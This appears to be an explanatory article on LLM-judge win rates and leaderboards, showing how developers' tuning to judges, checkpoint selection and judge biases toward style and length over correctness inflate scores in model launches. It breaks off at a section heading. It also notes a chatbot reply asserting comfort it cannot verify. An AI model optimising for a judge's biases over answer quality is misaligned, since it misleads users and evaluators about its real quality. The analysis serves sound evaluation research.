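# How LLM-judge win rates are distorted when they are used to promote new models

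## What is a win rate against an LLM judge, and what is it meant to measure?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text in reply to text. An LLM judge is an LLM used to evaluate other models' answers. A developer gives it a question and the answers, and it returns a score or picks the better answer. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer to an opponent's. Developers and researchers publish win rates on leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models. The win rate is used to estimate how often a person would prefer the model's answers, which is more expensive to measure directly.

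The method exists because much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer. A script can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but it can't mark a travel article. Older automatic measures compared each answer with reference answers that people had written beforehand. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this works poorly for open-ended requests because it is hard to collect enough reference answers to cover all the valid replies.

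Tests with fixed answers also miss differences that users notice at once. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares LLaMA-13B, a raw model that continues text, with Alpaca-13B, a version further trained to follow instructions. The two scored 47.0 and 48.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but 2.61 and 4.53 when OpenAI's GPT-4 graded their open-ended answers out of 10.

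Zheng and colleagues treat human ratings as the gold standard but call them "exceptionally slow and costly". AlpacaEval is a widely used benchmark with an LLM judge, and its developers found that 1,000 comparisons cost $300 and took about ten hours of working time with crowdworkers, compared with under $14 and 24 minutes with GPT-4. *AlpacaFarm*, the research simulator from which AlpacaEval grew, had already reported that simulated feedback cost one forty-fifth as much as feedback from crowdworkers.

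LLM judges were also attractive because their verdicts were more repeatable than people's. AlpacaEval's developers had four people judge each of about 650 pairs of answers, and one person's choice matched the majority of the other three only 65.7% of the time. GPT-4 matched the human majority 69.2% of the time, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance but no worse than a person. It was also far more consistent than people, differing from its own usual verdict in about 15% of cases. Other researchers can rerun such a judge, but only while its provider keeps the model available. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) warns that providers update closed models without notice and then retire them, which makes older results impossible to reproduce.

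### One AlpacaEval comparison, step by step

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, which its developers chose to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. One of them, which EvalScope's *AlpacaEval2.0* reproduces, is to name famous actors who started their careers on Broadway.

The model under test and a reference model both answer the question. The reference model is the same for every model tested. In AlpacaEval 2.0 it is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, whose answers were saved in advance. Its answer to the Broadway question has an introductory line, a numbered list beginning with Sarah Jessica Parker, and a closing paragraph about Broadway as a proving ground for talent.

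The software then puts the two answers in random order, since judges tend to favour whichever comes first, and inserts them into a standard prompt under the labels "m" and "M". *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prints the prompt in full. It describes the results as input to a leaderboard of the answers people prefer. The judge must reply with only the label of the output that is best "from a human perspective". The only criteria are "quality and relevance", with no rule about accuracy, length or layout, and no correct answer to check against. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues argue in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) that a benchmark with an LLM judge, unlike a test with known answers, needs judging criteria as well as a metric, and that the judge follows its own preferences where the instructions are incomplete.

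The judge, in AlpacaEval 2.0, is also GPT-4 Turbo. Before a language model writes a word it assigns a probability to each candidate, and AlpacaEval 2.0 records those probabilities in place of a bare verdict. If the judge puts 70% on the tested model's label, the model earns 0.7 for that instruction. If the two answers are identical, each side earns a half. After the last instruction the software takes the average:

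win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805

Here each p is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the reference model's on one instruction. Dubois and colleagues write the win rate as 100 times an expected value over instructions, which treats the 805 instructions as a sample. On the first AlpacaEval leaderboard, the standard error was around 1.5 points for models in the middle of the table, so a one-point lead could easily come from the choice of instructions.

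Under this formula, a model compared with itself scores exactly 50%, and swapping the tested model and the reference model changes the score to 100 minus the original. Because the score depends on the reference model and the judge, a win rate is meaningless unless both are named. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% on the first version of AlpacaEval, where the reference model was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a stronger reference model and a new judge, the GPT-4 entry had a win rate of 23.6%.

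The win rate also doesn't show why an answer lost. A loss over a clumsy paragraph counts the same as a loss over a dangerous factual error. AlpacaEval's developers describe the benchmark as a quick and cheap proxy for human evaluation on simple instructions, useful while a model is in development. They advise against relying on it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

### How Arena-Hard and MT-Bench differ

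Arena-Hard also uses a fixed opponent, but with different questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. They sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They removed prompts with fewer than six of these qualities, as well as topics with a low average score. The first version of the benchmark has 500 prompts, two from each of 250 remaining topics, and most are technical problems.

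The reference model is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution and then gives its preference on a five-point scale, so a large loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. It judges every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model.

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, usually grades each model on its own, so it produces a judge's score rather than a win rate. It consists of 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average over 160 replies. Zheng and colleagues note that grading single answers takes fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences between two models, and the grades may drift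 if the judge changes. Direct comparison is more sensitive, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so a hundred models make 4,950 pairs. A fixed reference model avoids that growth because each new model is compared only with the reference.

### From many votes to one rating

Chatbot Arena collects human preferences between models. Researchers from several universities launched it in May 2023 under the name LMSYS; the site later became LMArena and is now Arena. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and then picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion*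 (2025) reported that the total later passed 3 million.

Each vote concerns only two models. To get a ranking, the site turns all the votes into one strength score per model. It began with the Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. In that system the gap between two ratings, R(A) and R(B), predicts the result:

expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

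If A and B have equal ratings, each should win 50% of the time. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is about 0.56, and 1 / 1.56 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the time. A 200-point lead raises this to 76%. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a progress report on the site, lists GPT-4 Turbo at 1217 points and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at 1118. Voters should have preferred GPT-4 Turbo in about 64 of 100 meetings between the two, counting a tie as half a win for each.

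Chess federations adjust the ratings after every game, so recent games weigh more. That makes sense for people, who improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model does neither, and the order in which the votes arrive shouldn't matter. LMSYS therefore switched in December 2023 to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It uses the same curve in different units:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ(B) − ξ(A)))

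where ξ is a model's strength, and one unit of ξ equals about 174 Elo points. The difference lies in the fitting. The method takes all the votes together and looks for the set of strengths that makes the observed results most probable.

Suppose A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%. A Bradley-Terry fit to these results puts A 100 Elo points above B and B 100 points above C, which implies that A beats C 76% of the time. If voters preferred A to C only 60% of the time, no three ratings could reproduce all the results, and the fitted ratings would only approximate them. Giving each model a single rating therefore assumes that strength is one-dimensional. Arena-Hard also uses Bradley-Terry, but it compares every model only with the reference model, so its ratings are win rates on another scale and rank the models in the same order.

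### The case for trusting the judge

Researchers justified LLM judges by their agreement with people, which they measured in two ways. One was to compare verdicts on individual answers. On MT-Bench questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts, mostly graduate students, in 85% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. These figures exclude ties. When ties are included, and GPT-4's verdicts that changed with the order of the answers are counted as ties, agreement drops to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. GPT-4's agreement with the experts was also about 70% when the two models were close and nearly 100% when one was much stronger.

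The other way, and the usual one for leaderboards, is to compare whole rankings with Chatbot Arena's using a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when two lists put the models in the same order, −1 when one list is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's version uses the difference d between each model's positions on the two lists. For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)). If two lists of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Kendall's version is the share of model pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the share on which they disagree.

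Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0 with Chatbot Arena across 38 models and reported a Spearman correlation of 0.94, which rose to 0.98 after they corrected for answer length. Li and colleagues compared three benchmarks on 20 of the top models of April 2024 and also measured separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap.

| Benchmark | Spearman | Kendall | Separable pairs | Cost per model (US dollars) |
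|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.93 | 0.80 | 87% | 20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.92 | 0.78 | 83% | 10 |
| MT-Bench | 0.90 | 0.64 | 23% | 10 |

These are high correlations for 10 or 20 dollars, which explains why the method spread. But two rankings can correlate highly and still disagree on many pairs of models. A Kendall value of 0.80 among 20 models means that about 19 of the 190 pairs come out in the opposite order from the human ranking. MT-Bench reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.90 although it can confidently separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs. If two lists of 20 models differ only in the order of the top two, their Spearman correlation is still above 0.99, so a high correlation doesn't show that the lists agree on the best model. The correlation also depends on which models are ranked. For 20 strong, closely matched models, Lushtaku and colleagues found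 correlations of only 0.67 to 0.78 with general-purpose judges.

Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena's human ranking a "silver standard" because visitors to the site may go by surface features and overlook things that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. A win rate therefore uses the judge's verdict as a proxy for a voter's preference, which is itself a proxy for the quality of the answer.

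A proxy like win rate can become less reliable once people optimize for it. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For win rates, the regularity is the match between judges' rankings and human rankings, which researchers observed on models that already existed. Once developers select or train models for a high win rate, that match can weaken, because anything that sways the judge raises the score whether or not the answers improve.

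## How are win rates used to promote new models, and what does that reward?

Developers began quoting judge scores almost as soon as a usable judge, GPT-4, was released on 14 March 2023. Sixteen days later, the students and advisers who became LMSYS announced *Vicuna* (2023) as "An Open-Source Chatbot Impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT Quality". The asterisk pointed to a note describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

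The group that built Vicuna also ran the test. It used GPT-4 to write 80 questions, in categories from roleplay to maths, and collected answers from Vicuna and four other chatbots. GPT-4 then scored Vicuna's answer and a rival's side by side, each out of 10. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna scored 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

Comparing models by their share of points makes a weak model look close to a strong one. LLaMA-13B, from which the group built Vicuna, collected 74% of Vicuna's points, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. The ChatGPT result would have been less flattering as a win rate, because GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on only 45% of the questions. Vicuna's total also changed with its opponent, from 638 points when judged against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca-13B on the same questions. LMSYS put the 90% in the post's title, and warned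 in the body and the footnote that GPT-4 was poor at judging coding and maths and that the method was not yet rigorous.

### First on three benchmarks

In October 2024 the chip maker NVIDIA used more standard figures to promote a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that it had trained further to give more helpful answers. On the model card for *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct*, the company wrote that as of 1 October the model was "#1 on all three automatic alignment benchmarks", ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmarks were Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2.0 with the length correction, and MT-Bench. Versions of GPT-4 Turbo judged all three. NVIDIA tested its own model and took its rivals' Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores from the public leaderboards.

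| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Mean answer length on MT-Bench (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 79.3 | 57.5 | 8.74 | 1,752 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 79.2 | 52.4 | 8.81 | 1,620 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.3 | 39.3 | 8.49 | 1,665 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (the starting model) | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |

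The Arena-Hard lead over GPT-4o is larger than the margins of error. The AlpacaEval lead is only 0.1 points, far smaller than the standard errors of 1.65 and 1.47 points, so ranking first on that benchmark is very weak evidence that the model is better.

By 24 October, the model ranked ninth on Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, and 26th under "style control", a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. The Arena ranked a different set of models, so its ninth place isn't directly comparable to the earlier first place. NVIDIA added both Arena ranks to the model card, directly below the claim to first place.

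*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) describes the training method and reports scores before and after training on three tests that have known answers. MMLU went from 82.2 to 82.4, the school maths test GSM8K from 91.6 to 90.9, and the coding test HumanEval from 80.5 to 83.5. Over the same training, the Arena-Hard score rose by 29 points. More than half of Arena-Hard's prompts involve coding problems, but HumanEval rose by only three points, which suggests that much of the Arena-Hard gain came from something other than better code. This isn't proof, because HumanEval tests short functions, while Arena-Hard's judge assesses whole answers, including explanations.

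NVIDIA's model card uses scores from three benchmarks to describe the model as "edging out strong frontier models". Wang and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that the scores might not be enough to show how the model compared with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because people generally regard GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, as weaker than both, and it might not judge such models adequately. In a discussion thread on the model's page, ID0M's *Metrics compared to 3.1-70b Instruct by Meta*, a reply in the developers' name explained that they expected people to prefer the model's answers, based on the three benchmarks, but didn't expect gains in maths or coding. They were waiting for Chatbot Arena votes to check whether people did prefer the answers.

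NVIDIA's claim then appeared without the caution on a sales page, DeepInfra's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct*, where the hosting company offers the model for $1.20 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The page repeats the claim almost word for word, including the date 16 October 2024, below a banner for a newer model.

### Verified and community entries

NVIDIA limited its AlpacaEval claim to the leaderboard's "verified tab". AlpacaEval's maintainers mark an entry as verified when one of them has generated the model's answers and run the evaluation. They don't have the resources to do this for every model, so they offer it only to those near the top. For the other entries, developers in the community generate the answers, run the judge and submit the results themselves.

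*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best length-controlled scores before October 2024 as 57.5% on the verified list and 78.5% on the community list. NVIDIA's 57.6% was therefore enough for first place on the verified list but about 21 points below the top community score.

Verification guards against invented or hand-edited answers. It can't show whether a developer tuned the model to the judge, because a tuned model will produce the same winning answers when a maintainer runs it. The maintainers' advice against using AlpacaEval to decide on a release applies to verified scores too. They gave three reasons: the instructions may not represent advanced use, the judge may favour style over factual accuracy, and the benchmark doesn't measure the harm a model could do.

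NVIDIA made a smaller decision of this kind with a different benchmark, MT-Bench. During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and picks one to publish. Wang and colleagues used MT-Bench as a validation metric to choose a checkpoint, then reported that checkpoint's MT-Bench score.

### Judges in training as well as in testing

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek reported 87.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 and 92.3 on Arena-Hard. It ran both tests itself, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. To limit the effect of the judge's preference for long answers, it showed the judge only the final answer.

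The size of DeepSeek's lead over OpenAI's o1-mini depends on the benchmark, even though both benchmarks used the same judge. o1-mini scored almost 30 points lower than DeepSeek on AlpacaEval (57.8%) but almost the same on Arena-Hard (92.0). A developer with both results can choose which one to advertise.

DeepSeek also used an LLM judge to train the model. For questions without a checkable answer, it needed a reward model, a program that scores answers during training so that the model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. To create training examples for the reward model, DeepSeek had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. It also balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers across the dataset. The benchmark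 used a different model as its judge, but with the same kind of instructions.

In the last stage of training, which used this reward in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% and the Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. MMLU fell from 91.0 to 90.8, and accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. The gains can't all be attributed to the reward model, because the same stage included training on maths and code with checkable answers, and DeepSeek's rating on the programming site Codeforces rose from 1746 to 2029. Still, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the main gains of this stage were in instruction-following and benchmarks of user preference. This time human voters agreed with the judge, and a week after its release DeepSeek-R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena under style control, the setting in which NVIDIA's model had come 26th.

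Elon Musk's company xAI went further in making style a goal of training. In *Grok 4.1*, its launch post of 17 November 2025, the company wrote that it had optimised the model's "style, personality, helpfulness, and alignment", and that it had used "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models" to score such qualities at scale. It didn't name those models.

The post then gave scores from two benchmarks that use LLM judges. EQ-Bench3 tests emotional intelligence in 45 roleplay scenarios, most of them three turns long, and Creative Writing v3 has 32 writing prompts. xAI ran EQ-Bench3 itself with the official code and the prescribed judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. When xAI published its results, it was still working with the benchmarks' creators to add them to the leaderboards. The EQ-Bench3 score was 1586, according to an xAI post that TestingCatalog reproduced.

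One of xAI's examples suggests what the training changed. A user writes that they miss their cat so much it hurts. The old Grok replies in about 50 words, with sympathy and a question about a favourite memory. Grok 4.1's reply is more than twice as long and more vivid, mentioning 3 a.m. snacks and the spots where the cat used to sleep. It also tells the user, "You gave them a good life, and they knew it," which the model can't verify. Many people, and perhaps a judge, would still find the second reply kinder.

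xAI had human evidence too. It reported that Grok 4.1 beat the previous production model in 64.78% of blind comparisons on live traffic, and that it led the LMArena text leaderboard by 31 points over the best model from another company. xAI called this "a commanding margin". In the Elo formula, 31 points means that voters should prefer Grok 4.1 in about 54 of 100 meetings.

### GDPval-AA in the launches of 2026

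By 2026 developers were also advertising judge scores for office work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built GDPval-AA from GDPval, a set of professional tasks published by OpenAI. One task is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. An LLM judge compares two models' finished work without being told which model produced which, and Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings.

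When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it wrote that the model led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by about 144 Elo points on GDPval-AA and its own predecessor, Opus 4.5, by 190. Artificial Analysis ran the test and wrote in *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) that it had "worked with Anthropic" to test the model before launch. The Decoder gave the ratings as 1606 for Opus 4.6, 1462 for GPT-5.2 and 1416 for Opus 4.5. The 144-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 70%, and VentureBeat reported both figures to business readers.

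An outside tester removes one conflict of interest, since the developer no longer grades its own model, but the rating still leaves out cost. Artificial Analysis reported that Opus 4.6 used about 160 million tokens on the 220 tasks, 30 to 60% more than Opus 4.5, and was the most expensive model it had tested on GDPval-AA.

The effort a developer allows its model can matter as much as the choice of model. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 1830 on its highest effort setting and 1753 on the next one down. By the Elo formula, the higher setting should beat the lower one about 61% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 led the list with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, with margins of error of about 26 points either way. A nine-point lead means a win rate of 51%. Anthropic could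 truthfully advertise first place, but the margins of error were too wide to show with any confidence which of the three was best.

### Research papers

Academic papers promoting new methods rely on judge scores even more heavily than product launches do. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) write in *The Progress Illusion* that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation report results only from AlpacaEval. Preference optimisation trains a model to produce the answers that people or a judge prefer. In most of these papers, then, the only evidence that a new way of pleasing evaluators works comes from an LLM judge. The figure is best read as a rough estimate, because it comes from the paper's introduction, where it illustrates how common the practice is.

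The gains reported on AlpacaEval are small, typically about two points according to Xu and colleagues. They compared the rankings from length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. Across all models, Kendall's correlation was 0.87, which means that the two rankings agree on roughly 93% of pairs. For pairs less than two points apart, it was 0.20, or agreement on about 60%, when chance alone would give 50%. Authors are therefore using the benchmark to compare models that are much closer together than the ones on which it earned its reputation.

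Researchers keep reporting win rates by convention. A new method has to appear in the same table as the old ones, so researchers run the same benchmarks as their predecessors. Wang and colleagues justify their three benchmarks by citing three earlier papers that used them. An author who chose a different test would have to rerun every competing method on it and persuade reviewers that it was fair.

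### Conduct and motive

NVIDIA chose a checkpoint with the help of a judge and advertised that judge's score. DeepSeek trained with a benchmark's judging format and reported its results on that benchmark. xAI used models as graders in training and reported results graded by a model.

These examples don't show that developers intended to raise scores without improving answers. Zheng, Pang and colleagues write that the promotional benefit of a high win rate "may motivate tricks", but this is an inference about incentives. Some of what developers did suggests the opposite intention. NVIDIA trained its reward model on human preferences and published the disappointing human ranks, and DeepSeek took steps against length bias in both training and testing. Developers may also train with an LLM judge because they want answers that people like, can't afford millions of human ratings, and have few other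 options.

Little is publicly known about the tests that developers ran but did not report. The best-known evidence of selection before a launch comes from Meta's private tests of Llama 4 variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. For LLM judges, readers mostly see the scores that developers chose to publish.

Motive may matter less than it seems, because the incentives can distort the work of people who are entirely honest.

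### What happens to the work that nobody measures

In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked how an employer should pay a worker for several tasks when it can measure performance on only some of them. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores should expect them to teach tested skills more and put less effort into encouraging curiosity.

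In their model a worker divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer sees a noisy measure of each, x₁ and x₂, and pays

wage = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed salary and each α is the bonus per unit of measured output. If the employer can't measure the second task, α₂ is zero. Suppose also that the worker's personal cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂, so that an hour is equally tiring on either task. Then an hour on the first task earns a bonus, an hour on the second earns nothing, and the worker puts every hour into the first.

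This leads to their best-known result, that an employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay no bonus at all. The argument assumes that workers are willing to do some work for a fixed salary, and to divide it as the employer asks when neither task pays more.

A model developer is like an employee with two tasks, only one of which the employer measures. Here the employer is the developer's customers, investors and the press. The first task is to do whatever raises the judge's score. The second is everything the judge misses, which could include getting facts right when they take an hour to check, or staying reliable in the hundredth turn of a conversation. Developers have reason to favor the first task, but they don't abandon the second completely, because customers eventually notice.

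Say a team has 100 days. It spends a days on measured quality and b days on unmeasured quality, with diminishing returns, so that the results are √a and √b. If the team earns r per unit of the first and s per unit of the second, it will maximise

r√a + s√b, where a + b = 100

The team does best by dividing its days in proportion to the squares of the rewards, so that a/b = (r/s)². When both kinds of quality are rewarded equally, it spends 50 days on each and gets 7.07 units of both. If publicity doubles the reward for measured quality, the best ratio becomes 4 to 1, and the team spends 80 days on measured quality and 20 on unmeasured quality. Measured quality rises by 26%, to 8.94, and unmeasured quality falls by 37%, to 4.47. The leaderboard shows a large improvement, but a user who values both kinds equally gets about 5% less quality in total.

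The numbers are invented, but they show which assumptions matter. One is that the budget is fixed. If the publicity also brings in enough money to fund 112 days of work, the user ends up slightly better off even with the lopsided split. Another is that the two tasks compete. Some work, such as improving the model's reasoning, should both raise its score with a judge and help on tasks no judge scores, so rewarding the score would improve those tasks too.

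The launches fit neither extreme. NVIDIA's model gained 29 points on Arena-Hard and stayed about level on MMLU and school maths, so the training didn't noticeably damage those abilities. If the team gave anything up, it was other work they could have done in that time. DeepSeek's last stage of training raised both judge scores and programming results, but it also rewarded correct code directly, so both α₁ and α₂ in the formal model were above zero.

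### Why it is hard to abstain

Seeing this, a developer might decide not to tune its model to the judge. Suppose two developers have equally good models. First place is worth 10 in publicity, a tie gives each developer 5, and tuning a model to the judge subtracts 2 from its developer's total.

| | B doesn't tune | B tunes |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't tune** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
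| **A tunes** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A gets more by tuning whatever B does. If B doesn't tune, A gets 8 instead of 5, and if B does, A gets 3 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both tune and get 3 when they could have had 5, and they are still tied. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer only has to believe that the other will tune, and neither has to act in bad faith.

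A model can appear in win-rate comparisons even if its maker doesn't take part, because anyone with access to the model can test it. NVIDIA's table, for example, lists GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as models that NVIDIA's own model beat on Arena-Hard. If nobody has tested a model, its results are left blank. *DeepSeek-R1* takes its results for OpenAI's full o1 model from OpenAI's own reports, because the model was hard to access from mainland China. The o1 column has figures for maths, code and general knowledge, but only dashes for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

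OpenAI had little to lose from the dashes because o1 was already well known in the field. An unknown team has much more to lose, since its model may be one of dozens released that month. A high place on a familiar leaderboard is one of the few ways to get people who don't know the team to download its model.

### Leaderboard owners and buyers

People who run leaderboards have mixed incentives. A benchmark becomes important when developers quote it, and a company like Artificial Analysis gains attention when its rating appears in a major launch. Testing a model before release also requires the developer's cooperation, which a leaderboard owner might hesitate to risk. But a rating is worthless once buyers stop believing it. There's no sign in the Opus 4.6 case that Artificial Analysis went easy on its partner, and its announcement stated plainly that the model was the most expensive it had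 tested. For academic maintainers, the problem is simply that checking entries takes time and nobody pays them to do it.

Buyers make a high score valuable by using rankings to choose models. Testing several models properly on one's own work takes staff and weeks, while a ranking is free, so it makes sense for a busy buyer to start at the top of the list. But if most buyers do so, a developer gains more from moving up the list than from an improvement that only careful testing would reveal. A company that tests carefully has to supply all the staff and time itself, while its competitors also benefit from the pressure its testing puts on developers.

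The published numbers also make it easy to skip the careful test. "Approximately 70% of the time" is an estimate of how often one LLM judge would prefer Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.2 on 220 particular tasks, at an effort setting that a buyer may not want to pay for. A buyer could easily read it as a forecast of how often they would prefer Opus 4.6 themselves.

### The case for quoting win rates

Small teams often can't afford to compare their models without an LLM judge. Vicuna cost about $300 to train. Comparing 20 checkpoints on AlpacaEval would have cost nearly $5,000 at the rates its developers paid crowdworkers, against about $200 with an LLM judge. Without cheap judges, only large companies could have supported their claims with more than a few hand-picked examples.

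Judge scores are also quick. Zheng, Pang and colleagues note that a new model typically needs weeks or months to collect enough votes on Chatbot Arena. Well-known models are ranked sooner, DeepSeek-R1 within a week and NVIDIA's model within about three weeks. But a developer choosing between two training runs needs an answer the same day, before there is anything to release.

Unlike most advertising, a public benchmark score is something outsiders can check, by rerunning the test or noticing that a lead is smaller than the error. NVIDIA's claim to first place on AlpacaEval looks weak today because NVIDIA published the standard errors with it.

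## What do LLM judges reward besides the quality of an answer?

Researchers test what sways a judge besides quality by changing one feature of an answer, such as its length, while keeping the content the same. If the change consistently moves verdicts in one direction, they call the effect a bias.

Judges also vary at random. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same 500 pairs of answers from Arena-Hard v2.0 three times with identical instructions. About 21% of the prompts changed outcome from one run to another, for example from a win to a tie. The changes went in both directions, so the total score moved by only about a point. Random changes mostly cancel out over hundreds of prompts, but a bias towards a feature that one model uses more than its rivals does not.

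### The 2024 experiments on style and substance

Feuer and colleagues ran two early tests of what judges reward, both on Arena-Hard. In the criteria test, they asked the judge for an overall preference and for a preference on each of five criteria, without saying how much each should count. They then checked how closely models' overall scores followed their scores on each criterion. They used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. These are the averages for four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet):

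| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A model's style score therefore predicted its overall score almost perfectly, while its conciseness score barely predicted it. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, since the same judge produced both sets of scores and may have rated an answer's style highly because it already preferred that answer. Correctness also correlated strongly with the overall score, as one would expect if better models are better at most things.

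The altered-answer test comes closer to showing cause and effect. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their top-scoring model, a version of Llama 3 8B, changed them all in the same way, and had the judge score them again. To make the answers wrong, they changed one important fact in each by hand, for example from a claim that something is always true to one that it never is. They had GPT-4o mini make the other changes and told it to keep every factual claim.

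| Change to the answers | Fall in score | What would remain of a score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% | 46 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 43.5 |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% | 18.5 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% | 2 |

The judge penalised a short answer far more than a false one. The sarcasm result is less surprising, because the instruction was to be "obnoxious and irritating" and most people would also prefer the polite version. Sarcasm also affects the whole answer, while one wrong fact affects a sentence. Feuer and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the altered answers, so we don't know how much human scores would have fallen.

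To save money, the researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small model, as the judge in this test instead of Arena-Hard's usual GPT-4 Turbo. They studied only Arena-Hard and warned that other benchmarks with LLM judges might behave differently.

Newer judges are much better at recognising wrong answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labelled for objective correctness. GPT-4o mini agreed with the labels 68% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each agreed 96% of the time. A current judge would probably penalise the false facts more heavily than GPT-4o mini did, but JudgeBench doesn't show whether it would penalise them more heavily than it penalises brevity.

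Telling a judge to prioritize accuracy may not change the score much. When Yorke rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions to put accuracy first, the total score moved by half a point, which is within the margin of error. But the experiment compared only two models, and the result could also mean that GPT-4.1 already prioritized accuracy or that the models were about equally accurate.

### Longer answers

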